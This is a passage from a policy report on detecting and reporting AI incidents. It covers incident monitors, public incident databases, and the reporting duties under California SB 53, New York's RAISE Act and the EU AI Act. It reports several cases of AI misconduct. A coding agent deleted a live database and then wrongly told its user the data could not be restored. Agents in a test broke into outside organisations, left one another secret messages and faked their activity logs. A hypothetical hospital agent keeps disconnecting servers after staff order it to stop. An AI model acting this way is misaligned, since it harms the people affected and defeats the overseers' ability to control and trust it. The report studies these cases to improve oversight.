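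That estimate would need two numbers: the share of activity that the monitor covers and the share of incidents in that activity that it detects. A monitor that covered 85% of agent activity and detected 80% of the incidents there would catch 68% of all incidents, assuming that incidents were equally common in the activity it didn't cover. A company that reported ten incidents would then have had about 15. METR's estimate for OpenAI shows that outsiders can measure the first number. They could measure the second by planting staged incidents and counting how many the monitor flags.

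### Users, deployers and victims

Users can notice changes in a model's behaviour that its developer's tests miss. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily. Automated tests had looked good, and people who tried the update in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Users began posting examples of ChatGPT's absurd praise online, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

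The trial results also show a weakness in relying on users to notice harm. Many people enjoy flattery, so they may give a high rating to a flattering answer that harms them. Patients may not recognise bad medical advice. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a finding that one in four chatbot conversations concerns health or wellness, and warns that harm is hard to detect without systematic monitoring.

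Deployers are better placed to notice incidents because they can compare many cases. A hospital could check whether its AI system's summaries match the patients' records, and a bank could track how often staff reverse an AI system's decisions. These checks find ordinary errors that monitors for dangerous behaviour would miss.

An organisation may notice nothing unusual when an agent attacks it, as happened with Services Australia and two of Anthropic's victims. If the agent uses valid credentials, its access can look like a normal login. Hugging Face detected its intruder and kept a detailed log, but it is a technology company with a security team. A town council or a small charity would be much less likely to notice an attack.

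### Outside researchers

Researchers look for failures on purpose, so they find problems that ordinary use rarely exposes. In 2023 a group found that telling ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it print passages from its training data, including people's contact details. The group told OpenAI at the end of August and waited 90 days before publishing. Few customers would have found this by accident, and one who did might have taken it for a glitch.

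Researchers can also find harms that no single conversation reveals. MINT Lab's *Alignment Failures and Control* (2026) summarises an experiment in which language models generated example patients for each of 18 medical conditions, using ten versions of the prompt and 100 runs for each model and condition. In the median case, OpenAI's o3-mini produced a share of Black patients 44 percentage points higher than in US health statistics, and DeepSeek-R1 produced a share 31 points higher. A doctor who asked for one example patient would have had no reason to suspect a bias.

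Someone who finds a flaw in an AI system usually emails the developer, with no assurance of a reply. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that the reporting of AI flaws lags far behind that of software security flaws, and proposes three changes. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of conduct, so that a company could reproduce a flaw quickly. Developers would accept reports about a wide range of flaws and promise not to punish researchers who follow the rules. A new shared channel would pass each report to every company that the flaw affects.

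The promise matters because safety researchers may need to try to defeat a model's safeguards, which terms of service often forbid. A researcher who does so could lose their account or be sued. The safe harbour that Bommasani and colleagues want, a legal protection for outside researchers, would address the same risk.

Developers reasonably worry that a programme this wide would attract many trivial reports, and that details of a flaw shared with dozens of companies could leak to criminals before all of them have fixed it. Software companies manage both risks by sorting reports and agreeing a publication date. This is harder for AI, because a developer may only be able to make a flaw rarer. Even so, a shared channel seems worth the risk for flaws that affect several companies' models.

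Most outside researchers can test only released products, so they could not have found the OpenAI or Anthropic break-ins, which happened during the companies' own tests. Outside tests can show that a failure is possible, but they don't measure how often it happens to real users.

### Journalists and courts

Reporters can talk to victims, employees and companies, and so connect facts that nobody else has all of. The Wall Street Journal learned that OpenAI's staff had worried about the Tumbler Ridge user months before the shooting, which no search of public records could have shown. Such stories often depend on whistleblowers. Reporters also favour events with a victim, a famous company or a striking picture. A benefits system that wrongly delays thousands of small payments may get less coverage than a single bizarre remark by a chatbot.

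Courts can force companies to produce records that a reporter can only request. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. After his death, they had found long conversations with ChatGPT on his phone. They alleged that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content and that nobody intervened. If so, the company's system detected the danger, but the public learned of it only through the lawsuit.

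Litigation is slow, and it covers only people who suspect AI harmed them, can find a lawyer and have suffered enough harm to justify the cost. Many cases settle before trial, often on confidential terms that can keep the most useful evidence from everyone outside the case.

### Open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor how people use their copies. A hosting site can count downloads, but one download may serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers.

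In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could identify the attacker because its records matched the intrusion. If the agent had run on a downloaded model, the model's developer would have had no records to compare with the intrusion. Investigators would have had to trace the rented servers or the payments instead, much as they do after an ordinary cyberattack.

People can notice AI incidents from their results when the harm leaves public traces. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, searched a forum where offenders shared AI-generated images of this kind and established that they were making them with openly available models. This approach would not reveal a private chatbot that persuades a lonely person to stop taking medication.

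Companies that rent out computing power could fill part of the gap, because running a very large model takes expensive hardware. They could watch for signs of an attack without reading customers' data, and some already do this for ordinary hacking. But small models can run on a laptop, where no company can monitor them.

### Agents and the logs they need

An AI agent's mistake can involve several companies' systems without any one company seeing all of it. Suppose a travel agency's AI agent reads an email, takes a customer's passport number from a database, and pastes it into a hotel's public review form. The email provider sees a normal request, the database records an authorised search, and the hotel receives an odd review. The travel agency could work out what happened only if it had recorded every step the agent took.

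An agent's own account cannot replace that record. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin. The agent told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he could. Before anybody can reliably report an agent's error, someone must have kept:

- **The task.** The user's request, the deployer's standing instructions and the exact version of the model.
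- **The permissions.** The tools, accounts and passwords available to the agent, which help to show whether it exceeded its authority.
- **The actions.** Each command, the reply to it and the time. Anthropic's four incidents took place in runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours, so a summary could easily leave out the crucial minute.
- **The hand-offs.** A shared identifier that follows the task when one agent passes work to another, including one at a different company.
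- **The other side.** The visited service's own log, with some way to tell whose agent made the request.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes similar measures: identifiers for agents, real-time monitoring and logs of their activity. Hugging Face went five days without knowing whose agents had attacked it, which identifiers might have prevented. Identifiers would do little against criminals, who would omit or forge them, but would help trace accidents caused by companies that have nothing to gain from hiding.

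The logs also have to be protected from the agent, which could delete or overwrite them if it has wide permissions, and someone has to review them. Anthropic acknowledged that it and its partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped expose the open internet connection sooner.

Whether an incident is noticed also depends on how long companies keep logs. The EU AI Act requires companies to keep the logs they control from high-risk systems for at least six months. Anthropic found its January incident in August, and would have missed it if it had deleted its records after six months. But longer storage puts more private conversations at risk of theft, and some business customers insist that a developer store none of theirs. One compromise is to keep records of an agent's actions longer than the personal text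 around them, although the two are often hard to separate.

### The public databases

Three public collections are meant to show what is going wrong across all of AI. They rely mostly on press reports, so they tend to miss incidents the press doesn't cover.

The AI Incident Database accepts events in which an AI system allegedly contributed, or nearly contributed, to harming people, property or the environment. The allegation doesn't have to be proved. Anyone can submit a news story or other public report, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. Editors also search for cases themselves. They added 109 incidents from February to April 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*) and 148 from May to July. The incident numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July and has since passed 1,700.

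The non-profit behind the AI Incident Database needs steadier funding. It has announced a one-year trial partnership that gives AI safety and compliance organisations early access to data and direct input into the database's development. This may keep the editors paid, but the partners may care more about some kinds of incident than others.

The OECD's monitor can cover far more stories than a few editors could read because software does most of the selecting. At its launch in 2023, it drew on a news service that processed more than 150,000 English-language articles a day. Software groups articles about the same event, and a language model judges whether the event is an incident or a hazard and what kind of harm it involves. But an error in the model's instructions can affect thousands of entries, and the software may count two differently worded stories about one event as two incidents.

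The third collection, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's entries by type of risk, cause and severity, and gathers no cases of its own. In one edition, 51% of the incidents were intentional, and 329 of the 426 involving malicious actors were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Only 2% happened before a system was deployed. That share is probably so small because outsiders rarely hear about events inside a developer. The OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins all belong to that 2%.

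The tracker reuses the AI Incident Database's entries, so a trend that appears in both has not been independently confirmed. The OECD's monitor is more independent, but a matching trend there may still reflect the same news coverage.

### What a rising count can show

The AI Incident Database's count for 2025 was 362, which was 55% more than the year before, according to Foxxe Labs' *Stanford AI Index 2026*. This doesn't mean that AI became 55% more dangerous. The count depends on three things:

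incidents in the database = uses of AI × incidents per use × share of incidents that reach the database

If AI use grew by 30% and the share of incidents reaching the database rose from 10% to 12%, the count would rise by 56% even if each use was as safe as before. Use has been growing fast. Bengio and colleagues put the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more in February 2026, and the UN's scientific panel put weekly users of conversational AI at over a billion in July, though the two figures may not measure the same thing.

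The share of incidents that reaches the database also changes, partly because of where the editors look. Early in 2026, Atherton searched news and fact-checking sites in south-eastern Europe and found incidents that the database had missed. Atherton explains that the next batch included a cluster of reports from Kosovo and a backlog of older cases. The 36% rise between the two batches therefore reflects editorial work as well as new events. It also suggests that many more cases remain unrecorded in languages that nobody has searched.

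*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 incidents covered by 4,743 press reports, or about five reports per incident. Counting reports instead of incidents would therefore measure press attention. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 750 cases and found that some have no clear boundaries. If scammers reuse a fake video of a politician in 40 advertisements, for example, editors could record one incident or 40. The total could therefore change only because editors started counting differently.

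The AI Incident Database publishes charts of the delay between an incident and its first report, and of which outlets supply the reports. Because of this delay, counts for the latest months are always too low. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* warns that the true number is probably higher and that past years' figures change as editors add cases. None of this work measures the share of all AI incidents that reaches the press, which is needed to turn a count into a rate.

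Comparisons between types of harm are no more reliable. In the MIT tracker, more incidents involved systems for making deepfake videos than systems for any other purpose. Deepfakes may be the most common harm, but they are also easier to notice than wrong medical advice given to one person in private. They are public and easy to illustrate, and fact-checkers routinely look for them. Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI-assisted scams and similar crimes are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and serious they are remain limited.

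The databases are most useful for showing that a kind of harm exists and collecting examples of it. They can also give a minimum number of cases. To measure a trend, editors could search the same sources in several languages every month, using the same terms, and separately publish the number of incidents they find. If developers supplied the number of uses, editors could calculate incidents per million uses. This rate would still depend on press attention, but a rise in it would be much better evidence of growing danger than the totals people quote now.

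## Who must report, to whom and how fast

The public databases mostly contain what journalists have found out. To learn what developers know, a government has to require them to report it. By December 2026, California had such a law in force, New York's was due to start on 1 January 2027, and the European Union required reports from developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The EU had also adopted a reporting duty for makers of high-risk AI systems, but had postponed the rules that duty depends on. The deadlines range from 24 hours to 15 days, all counted from when a company learns of an incident.

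### California's SB 53

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Its reporting duty covers every *frontier developer*, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting those for any later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A hospital, bank or software company that uses somebody else's model has no duty to report under SB 53.

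A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, which could be the police, for example, rather than Cal OES.

SB 53's 24-hour rule applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, and most of those involve actual harm. If a model took over the controls of a chemical plant and nobody could stop it, the law probably wouldn't require a warning until somebody was hurt, unless the model had also deceived its developer.

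According to the text that AGORA reproduces, Cal OES's reporting mechanism must include four items:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short, plain statement describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

A developer could supply all four without naming the model, the victim or the cause. Cal OES can presumably add questions to its form, but SB 53 gives it no explicit power to demand records or interview staff. After the Hugging Face breach, Arnold and Llerena listed what a government would want to know, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long the company took to detect the breach, and whether similar incidents had happened before. They argue that agencies need investigative powers because officials often can't tell which details matter until after a serious event.

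Members of the public can report critical safety incidents too. Cal OES must review reports from frontier developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public. The law encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving less powerful models.

The codified section on Counsel Stack exempts the reports from California's public-records law. Cal OES and the state's attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The list of recipients doesn't include victims or other developers.

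From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the governor and legislature an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Anonymising the information will be difficult if there are few incidents. If only one developer reports in a year, almost any useful detail could identify it, so the agency may publish little more than the number of incidents.

Large frontier developers must send Cal OES summaries of internal-use risk even if no incident has occurred. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. Within the agency, only staff with a specific need to know may read reports about internal use. The provision on sharing reports with other parts of government doesn't mention the summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, because these assessments are among the most likely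 sources of information about threats to national security.

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A smaller frontier developer, such as a start-up that trained a frontier model and has revenue of $400 million, must also report but faces no civil penalty under the law if it doesn't. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, describes the whole law as applying to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which leaves out the smaller developers that must also report.

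SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if they don't follow it. The law contains no general duty to monitor for incidents, but this requirement comes close to one for large developers. For example, a company that commits in its framework to reviewing its agents' logs every day has to do so. Because companies write their own frameworks, a cautious lawyer might prefer a vaguer commitment.

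### California's first year

Early in 2026, Cal OES had not yet released its reporting system and was giving out contact details instead, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The agency has since opened an online portal where developers and the public can file incident reports confidentially, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page of the Cal OES centre coordinating the state's response to cyberattacks. The portal also accepts the summaries about internal use.

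The number of reports filed does not appear to be public. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. Even if no reports had been filed, that wouldn't show whether developers are complying, since they may have had no incidents to report.

At the same hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He made that judgement before late August, when METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, which OpenAI had allowed to investigate, found that OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

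Faking logs looks much more like deceiving the developer than anything in the July accounts did. But SB 53 also requires evidence of "materially increased catastrophic risk", and a company could argue that the breach didn't demonstrate it. The law gives Cal OES no procedure for making a binding decision on this. The developer decides first, and if the attorney general disagrees, the attorney general has to sue.

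The outside investigation was also narrower than a regulator would probably accept. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited it to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded.

Bonta, the state's attorney general, sought the missing information by subpoenaing OpenAI as part of a broader inquiry into incidents involving its models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. CBS News also reported that his November lawsuit alleged a public nuisance and violations of the state's unfair competition law. The attorney general could therefore act on the Hugging Face breach without an SB 53 report, but only after the companies had made it public, since a subpoena can't help with an incident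 that nobody outside the company suspects.

On 18 November, California published recommendations for strengthening its AI safety framework, summarised in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). They would expand incident reporting, require companies to have independently verified plans for shutting down their models, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These proposals don't change anyone's duties yet. The shutdown power would depend heavily on the reporting, because officials would need to know that a model was malfunctioning before they could order a company to stop it.

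Cal OES will also need people who can interpret the reports it receives. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, describes how to sort incident information as one of the early choices that will shape California's system for years. Michael Chen, one of the report's writers, has since joined Cal OES, which is encouraging but only weak evidence that the agency is ready for a complicated incident.

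### New York's RAISE Act

New York's final text copies much of California's, including the four items in a report, the public's right to file, and the exemption from public-records law. It differs most in its main deadline. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives a frontier developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it has determined, or has grounds to reasonably believe, that one has occurred. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's and has the same weakness.

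Reports go to a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The law applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so a Californian company isn't exempt just because it has no office there. The law does exempt accredited universities in the state when they do academic research.

The office will have some tools that Cal OES lacks under SB 53. A large frontier developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement. The statement identifies the company's owners and three contacts, the first of whom is responsible for answering government inquiries. Developers must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. These statements give the office a list of the large companies that must report to it, and contacts to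 call when one of them is in the news.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires large developers to pay the office's running costs in proportional shares. This may matter as much as the shorter deadline, because a body that receives few reports and has no dedicated income is easy to cut in a bad budget year. The office also has broad powers to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

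The internal-use summaries follow nearly the same timetable as in California, but the office must agree to any alternative schedule. The office can send both the summaries and the incident reports to other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the attorney general. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, only large developers face penalties and only the attorney general can sue. The first annual report is due in 2028, a year after California's.

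Illinois has the third such law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three states use the same definition, so a developer that works out whether an event qualifies in one state has largely answered the question for the other two.

### Two duties in the European Union

The EU AI Act divides incident reporting between the companies that supply high-risk AI systems and the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

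Article 73 covers high-risk systems. The *provider*, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. This authority is the national regulator that checks whether products on sale follow the rules. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than a fixed deadline.

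Article 55 covers general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. The Act's computing threshold for these models is a tenth of that in the state laws. The developer must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act sets no deadline in days, but the voluntary code of practice does for developers that sign it.

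| Event | Article 73: high-risk systems | Code of practice: general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

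Article 73 also sets a two-day deadline for widespread infringements, which are roughly violations of EU law that harm people in several member states.

Under both sets of rules, a company can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. The code goes further than the state laws by requiring the developer to send an update at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These reports must describe the chain of events, the harm, the model involved and the company's response, and eventually analyse the root cause, whereas California requires only four brief items.

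Only the EU gives deployers a role. A deployer that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it takes on the provider's reporting duty.

In 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. For uses on the Act's list of sensitive areas, such as hiring and emergency triage, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts and many medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but those rules determine which systems count as high-risk, so in practice Article 73 probably binds nobody until December 2027.

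Even then, Article 73 will add little for medical devices. Manufacturers already report deaths and injuries under the EU's device rules, so the article requires them to report only infringements of fundamental rights.

The delay did not change the duty on general-purpose models, which has applied since August 2025. Developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. The Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €10 billion in turnover, that is €300 million. California could seek at most $1 million from the same company for one unreported incident.

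### A hospital, from Monday to Wednesday

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to manage its computer network. A software company built the agent on a large frontier developer's model. On Monday 11 January 2027, the agent begins disconnecting servers and carries on after staff tell it to stop. They shut it down and restore the network on Tuesday. On Wednesday a patient dies because doctors saw a blood test result too late. That day the software company sends its logs to the developer, which accepts that it lost control of the model and that this caused the death.

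The table shows who would owe a report if the hospital were in each place.

| Law | Model developer | Software company | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Cal OES by Thursday 28 January | Not bound | Not bound |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Financial Services office by Saturday 16 January | Not bound | Not bound |
| 24-hour rule in both states | An appropriate authority by Thursday 14 January, if more people are in imminent danger | Not bound | Not bound |
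| EU Article 55 and the code | AI Office without undue delay; for those who sign the code, by Saturday 23 January | Not bound | Not bound |
| EU Article 73 in January 2027 | Not bound | Not bound | Not bound |
| EU Article 73 after the delay, if the agent is high-risk | Not bound | National authority within 10 days of learning of the death | Software company immediately, then the national authority |

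On Monday and Tuesday, these laws do not require anyone in the United States to report the disruption, even though it endangers every patient whose treatment depends on the network. The disruption becomes a critical safety incident only when a patient dies on Wednesday. The 24-hour rule comes too late for that patient, but it could protect others, for instance if the same agent is running in other hospitals.

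The state duties also depend on the phrase "loss of control". If the agent had disconnected the servers because a technician gave it a bad instruction, the patient would still have died, but the developer would have a strong argument that it never lost control of the model. If that argument were accepted, the developer would not have to report to California or New York. A signatory to the EU code would probably still have to report, because the code covers deaths to which the model may have contributed indirectly.

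The example also assumes that the software company is frank with the developer. Neither state law requires this, and the company's lawyers might well advise it to say as little as possible while the family considers a lawsuit. If the developer never hears of the death, it never discovers an incident, and the 15-day or 72-hour deadline never starts running. The EU's rule that a deployer must inform the provider sensibly addresses part of this problem, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and an agent that does ordinary network maintenance may not be one.

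Health and cybersecurity laws may separately require the hospital to report a death or a network failure. Those reports would go to officials who know hospitals, but might describe the event as a computer outage without mentioning the AI model.

The developer might also have to report a death in New York to both New York and California, because SB 53's reporting section doesn't limit the duty to incidents in California. One report would be due by Saturday and the other 12 days later. The required items are the same, so it would be simpler to send both states the same report by the earlier deadline.

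### Federal law and pre-emption

The United States still has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so whether a developer has to report depends largely on state law. Federal law can override, or *pre-empt*, state law. Under its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

Members of Congress and the White House have both tried to override the states. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. An executive order can't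 repeal a state law by itself, and California and New York have continued with their laws.

Trump later met the leaders of the largest AI companies to sign an accord that commits them to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News's article on the subpoena. The accord is voluntary, so it creates no legal duty to report anything.

Senate negotiators began drafting a bill in September 2026 that would require frontier developers to minimise catastrophic risks and submit to federal assessments, according to the newsletter AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*. OpenAI called for national requirements that include incident reporting the same week. AI Central suspects that large companies favour such rules partly because smaller competitors would find them harder to afford. That worry is reasonable for audits and embedded evaluators but much weaker for incident reporting, because a company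 with no incidents has to monitor its models but has no reports to write.

California and New York have both prepared for a federal reporting rule that doesn't override their own. Each state's office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's reporting requirements. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, but breaking that standard counts as breaking the state law.

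New York requires a developer that chooses the federal route to send the state a copy of each report at the same time as it sends the original to the federal government. California doesn't require a copy, so if a federal agency began collecting reports and didn't share them, Cal OES might not learn of incidents at California companies. California could fix this by adopting New York's requirement.

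Congress could do the same in a law that pre-empts state rules. A single national form and deadline would save developers work, and states could still receive copies. A law that cancelled the state duties without replacing them would be harder to justify, because US officials would then depend on whatever companies chose to disclose.

### Which body should receive reports

California and New York both considered having their attorneys general handle incident reports, but chose other agencies. The July 2025 version of SB 53 put the attorney general in charge of the reporting system, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis. By September, the Assembly was describing a version that gave the job to the emergency agency. New York made a similar change in its final negotiations, moving the reports to the financial regulator partly to align with California, according to MultiState's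 *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

An attorney general can issue subpoenas and sue, as Bonta's case against OpenAI shows, which helps in getting answers from a reluctant company. But a company's lawyers will probably review a report closely if it goes to a likely opponent in court. Neither state completely separates receiving reports from enforcing the law, so a developer's report could reach a prosecutor in both. Cal OES may forward a report to state agencies, and the New York office must consider sending its reports to the attorney general.

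An emergency agency like Cal OES is well suited to an incident that is still going on. Its cybersecurity centre already works with state, federal and local authorities, and could warn other hospitals about a dangerous agent within hours. But SB 53 makes poor use of this strength, because Cal OES may not receive the ordinary report until day 15 and the developer can send the 24-hour warning to another authority. Cal OES could therefore be among the last to learn of an emergency.

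Cal OES is less obviously suited to working out why a model failed. Its experience with fires and earthquakes is of little help in understanding training environments or deceptive reasoning, and SB 53 doesn't let the agency compel a developer to explain them.

New York's financial regulator is used to supervising secretive companies, writing detailed rules and receiving notices of cyber incidents from banks and insurers within 72 hours. It has little experience with AI models, but it can hire specialists with the developers' money. It also has a continuing relationship with the companies it supervises, unlike an agency that hears from them only after a disaster. The danger is that AI will remain a minor concern in a department whose main job is finance.

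The EU's AI Office is the closest to a specialist body. It can request documents from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines, so it can seek information that a four-item form leaves out. But it both receives reports and punishes companies, and it isn't an emergency service. Reports about high-risk systems will also go to national authorities instead. If Article 73 applied to the hospital's agent, the AI Office and a national regulator could each receive only part of the information about the incident.

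A specialist AI office with the power to demand information looks like the best main recipient, because most reports will need technical analysis more than an emergency response. It would still need an arrangement with an emergency agency that is staffed around the clock. Both could use one portal, where reporters would state whether anyone is in immediate danger and urgent reports would go straight to the duty officer. New York could build this under its current law. California would probably need to give Cal OES more specialists and more power, or create another office.

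Arnold and Llerena expect the federal government to take the lead when a report raises serious national security concerns, since states often lack the expertise and political legitimacy to do so. A state office that receives evidence of an AI-assisted weapons plot should be able to forward it to the federal government the same day, without a long discussion about trade secrets first.

### Speed and accuracy

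The event that starts the reporting period can matter more than the period's length. Suppose a developer first suspects on 1 March that its model caused a death. By 5 March it has enough evidence for a reasonable belief, and it finishes investigating on 31 March. New York would require a report by 8 March. California's deadline depends on when the developer "discovered" the incident, a word that SB 53 doesn't define. The report would be due on 16 March if suspicion counts as discovery, or on 15 April if discovery requires confirmation.

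Mondaq advises companies to define "discover" for themselves when they set up their procedures. A company that does so has a reason to choose the later date. New York's wording is better because it prevents a developer from postponing the deadline by investigating slowly.

A report written in 72 hours will contain more mistakes than one written in 15 days. Even after four weeks, OpenAI's first email about the Medicare breach wrongly suggested that its model hadn't accessed credentials. But an early report doesn't have to explain everything. Arnold and Llerena suggest that when rapid reporting would interfere with fixing the problem, developers should send only a simple notice at first, then a thorough report once they have resolved it. They also think reports of many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, can wait longer than reports of emergencies.

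The state laws allow a developer that learns more after its first report to file an amended one, but they don't require it. An early guess about the cause could therefore stay in the file permanently. The EU code is a better model because it requires updates and a final report. California's SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it at least exempts those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

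A short deadline also helps only if someone is ready to act on the report. In the hospital example, New York's deadline falls on a Saturday. If nobody at the Department of Financial Services opens the report until Monday, the developer has given up two days of investigation with no benefit. The federal road safety agency dropped its one-day crash deadline for much the same reason.

The people who most need a fast warning are often outside government. A hospital can disconnect an agent within minutes if somebody tells it to, while a regulator would first have to find out which hospitals use it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to notify authorities, but not the organisation their model has harmed. Even if the Medicare breach had met both laws' definitions of a reportable incident, OpenAI could have complied by notifying the California and New York authorities without telling Services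 Australia.

A better rule would require three messages. Within 24 hours of a reasonable suspicion, the developer would tell the affected organisation and the emergency agency what seems to be happening and whether it has stopped. Within 72 hours, it would send the specialist office a basic report, marked as provisional. It would then have to give a full account of the cause within about two months, with updates in between. The first message would have to cover dangerous events even before anyone is hurt, which neither state's definition allows for most incidents. The extra work for developers would be modest, because the early messages would usually take an hour or two to write, and a company dealing with a serious incident has to establish the same facts anyway.

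## How reports become findings

Even a full and honest report is one account of one event. Before anyone can learn from it, the receiving body has to check it, compare it with other reports, establish the cause and get somebody to fix the problem. How much of this the body can do depends first on what information the reporter had to provide. With only the four short items California requires, an analyst couldn't tell whether two reports concerned the same model.

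### What goes on the form

The OECD wants countries to collect the same information so that they can learn from one another's incidents. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes 29 questions, chosen from 88 gathered from four existing sources, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls. Seven are compulsory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, the reporter's details, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm.

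The system's name and version are optional. That suits a public form, because a parent who reports a chatbot's advice to a child may not know which model the product runs on, but it is much less suitable for a regulator collecting reports from developers, who nearly always know. Perset and colleagues let countries make more questions compulsory, and the version is the obvious first choice.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, designed its list for mandatory reports of both incidents and near misses. In *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) propose that companies attach a model card, a system card and a datasheet, which describe the model, the product around it and the training data. They also divide severity into seven factors: the harm's acuteness, its duration, its frequency, the number of people affected, whether it fell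 on one group more than others, whether it can be put right, and whether the people affected could challenge the system's output or opt out. Members of the public would get a shorter form.

The European Union has one form for high-risk systems and another for general-purpose models. The draft for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has spaces for a serial number, a lot number and a firmware version, which suit physical devices better than chatbots. It has a single text field for what went wrong, the effects and the probable cause.

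| | OECD | CSET | EU, high-risk systems (draft) | EU, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Optional | In the attached model card | Software version | Model involved |
| Settings | No separate item | No separate item | No separate item | No separate item |
| Tools available to an agent | No separate item | No separate item | No separate item | No separate item |
| Deployment context | Optional: industry, business function, breadth of use, autonomy | Purpose, sector, location, existing safeguards | Intended purpose, type of operator | Chain of events |
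| Type of harm | Compulsory | Included | Included | Included |
| Severity | Compulsory, five levels | Seven factors | Category of harm, estimated number of users affected | Harm and the people affected |
| Logs | Possible as supporting material | No separate item | No separate item | Description of the evidence; inputs and outputs in the final analysis |

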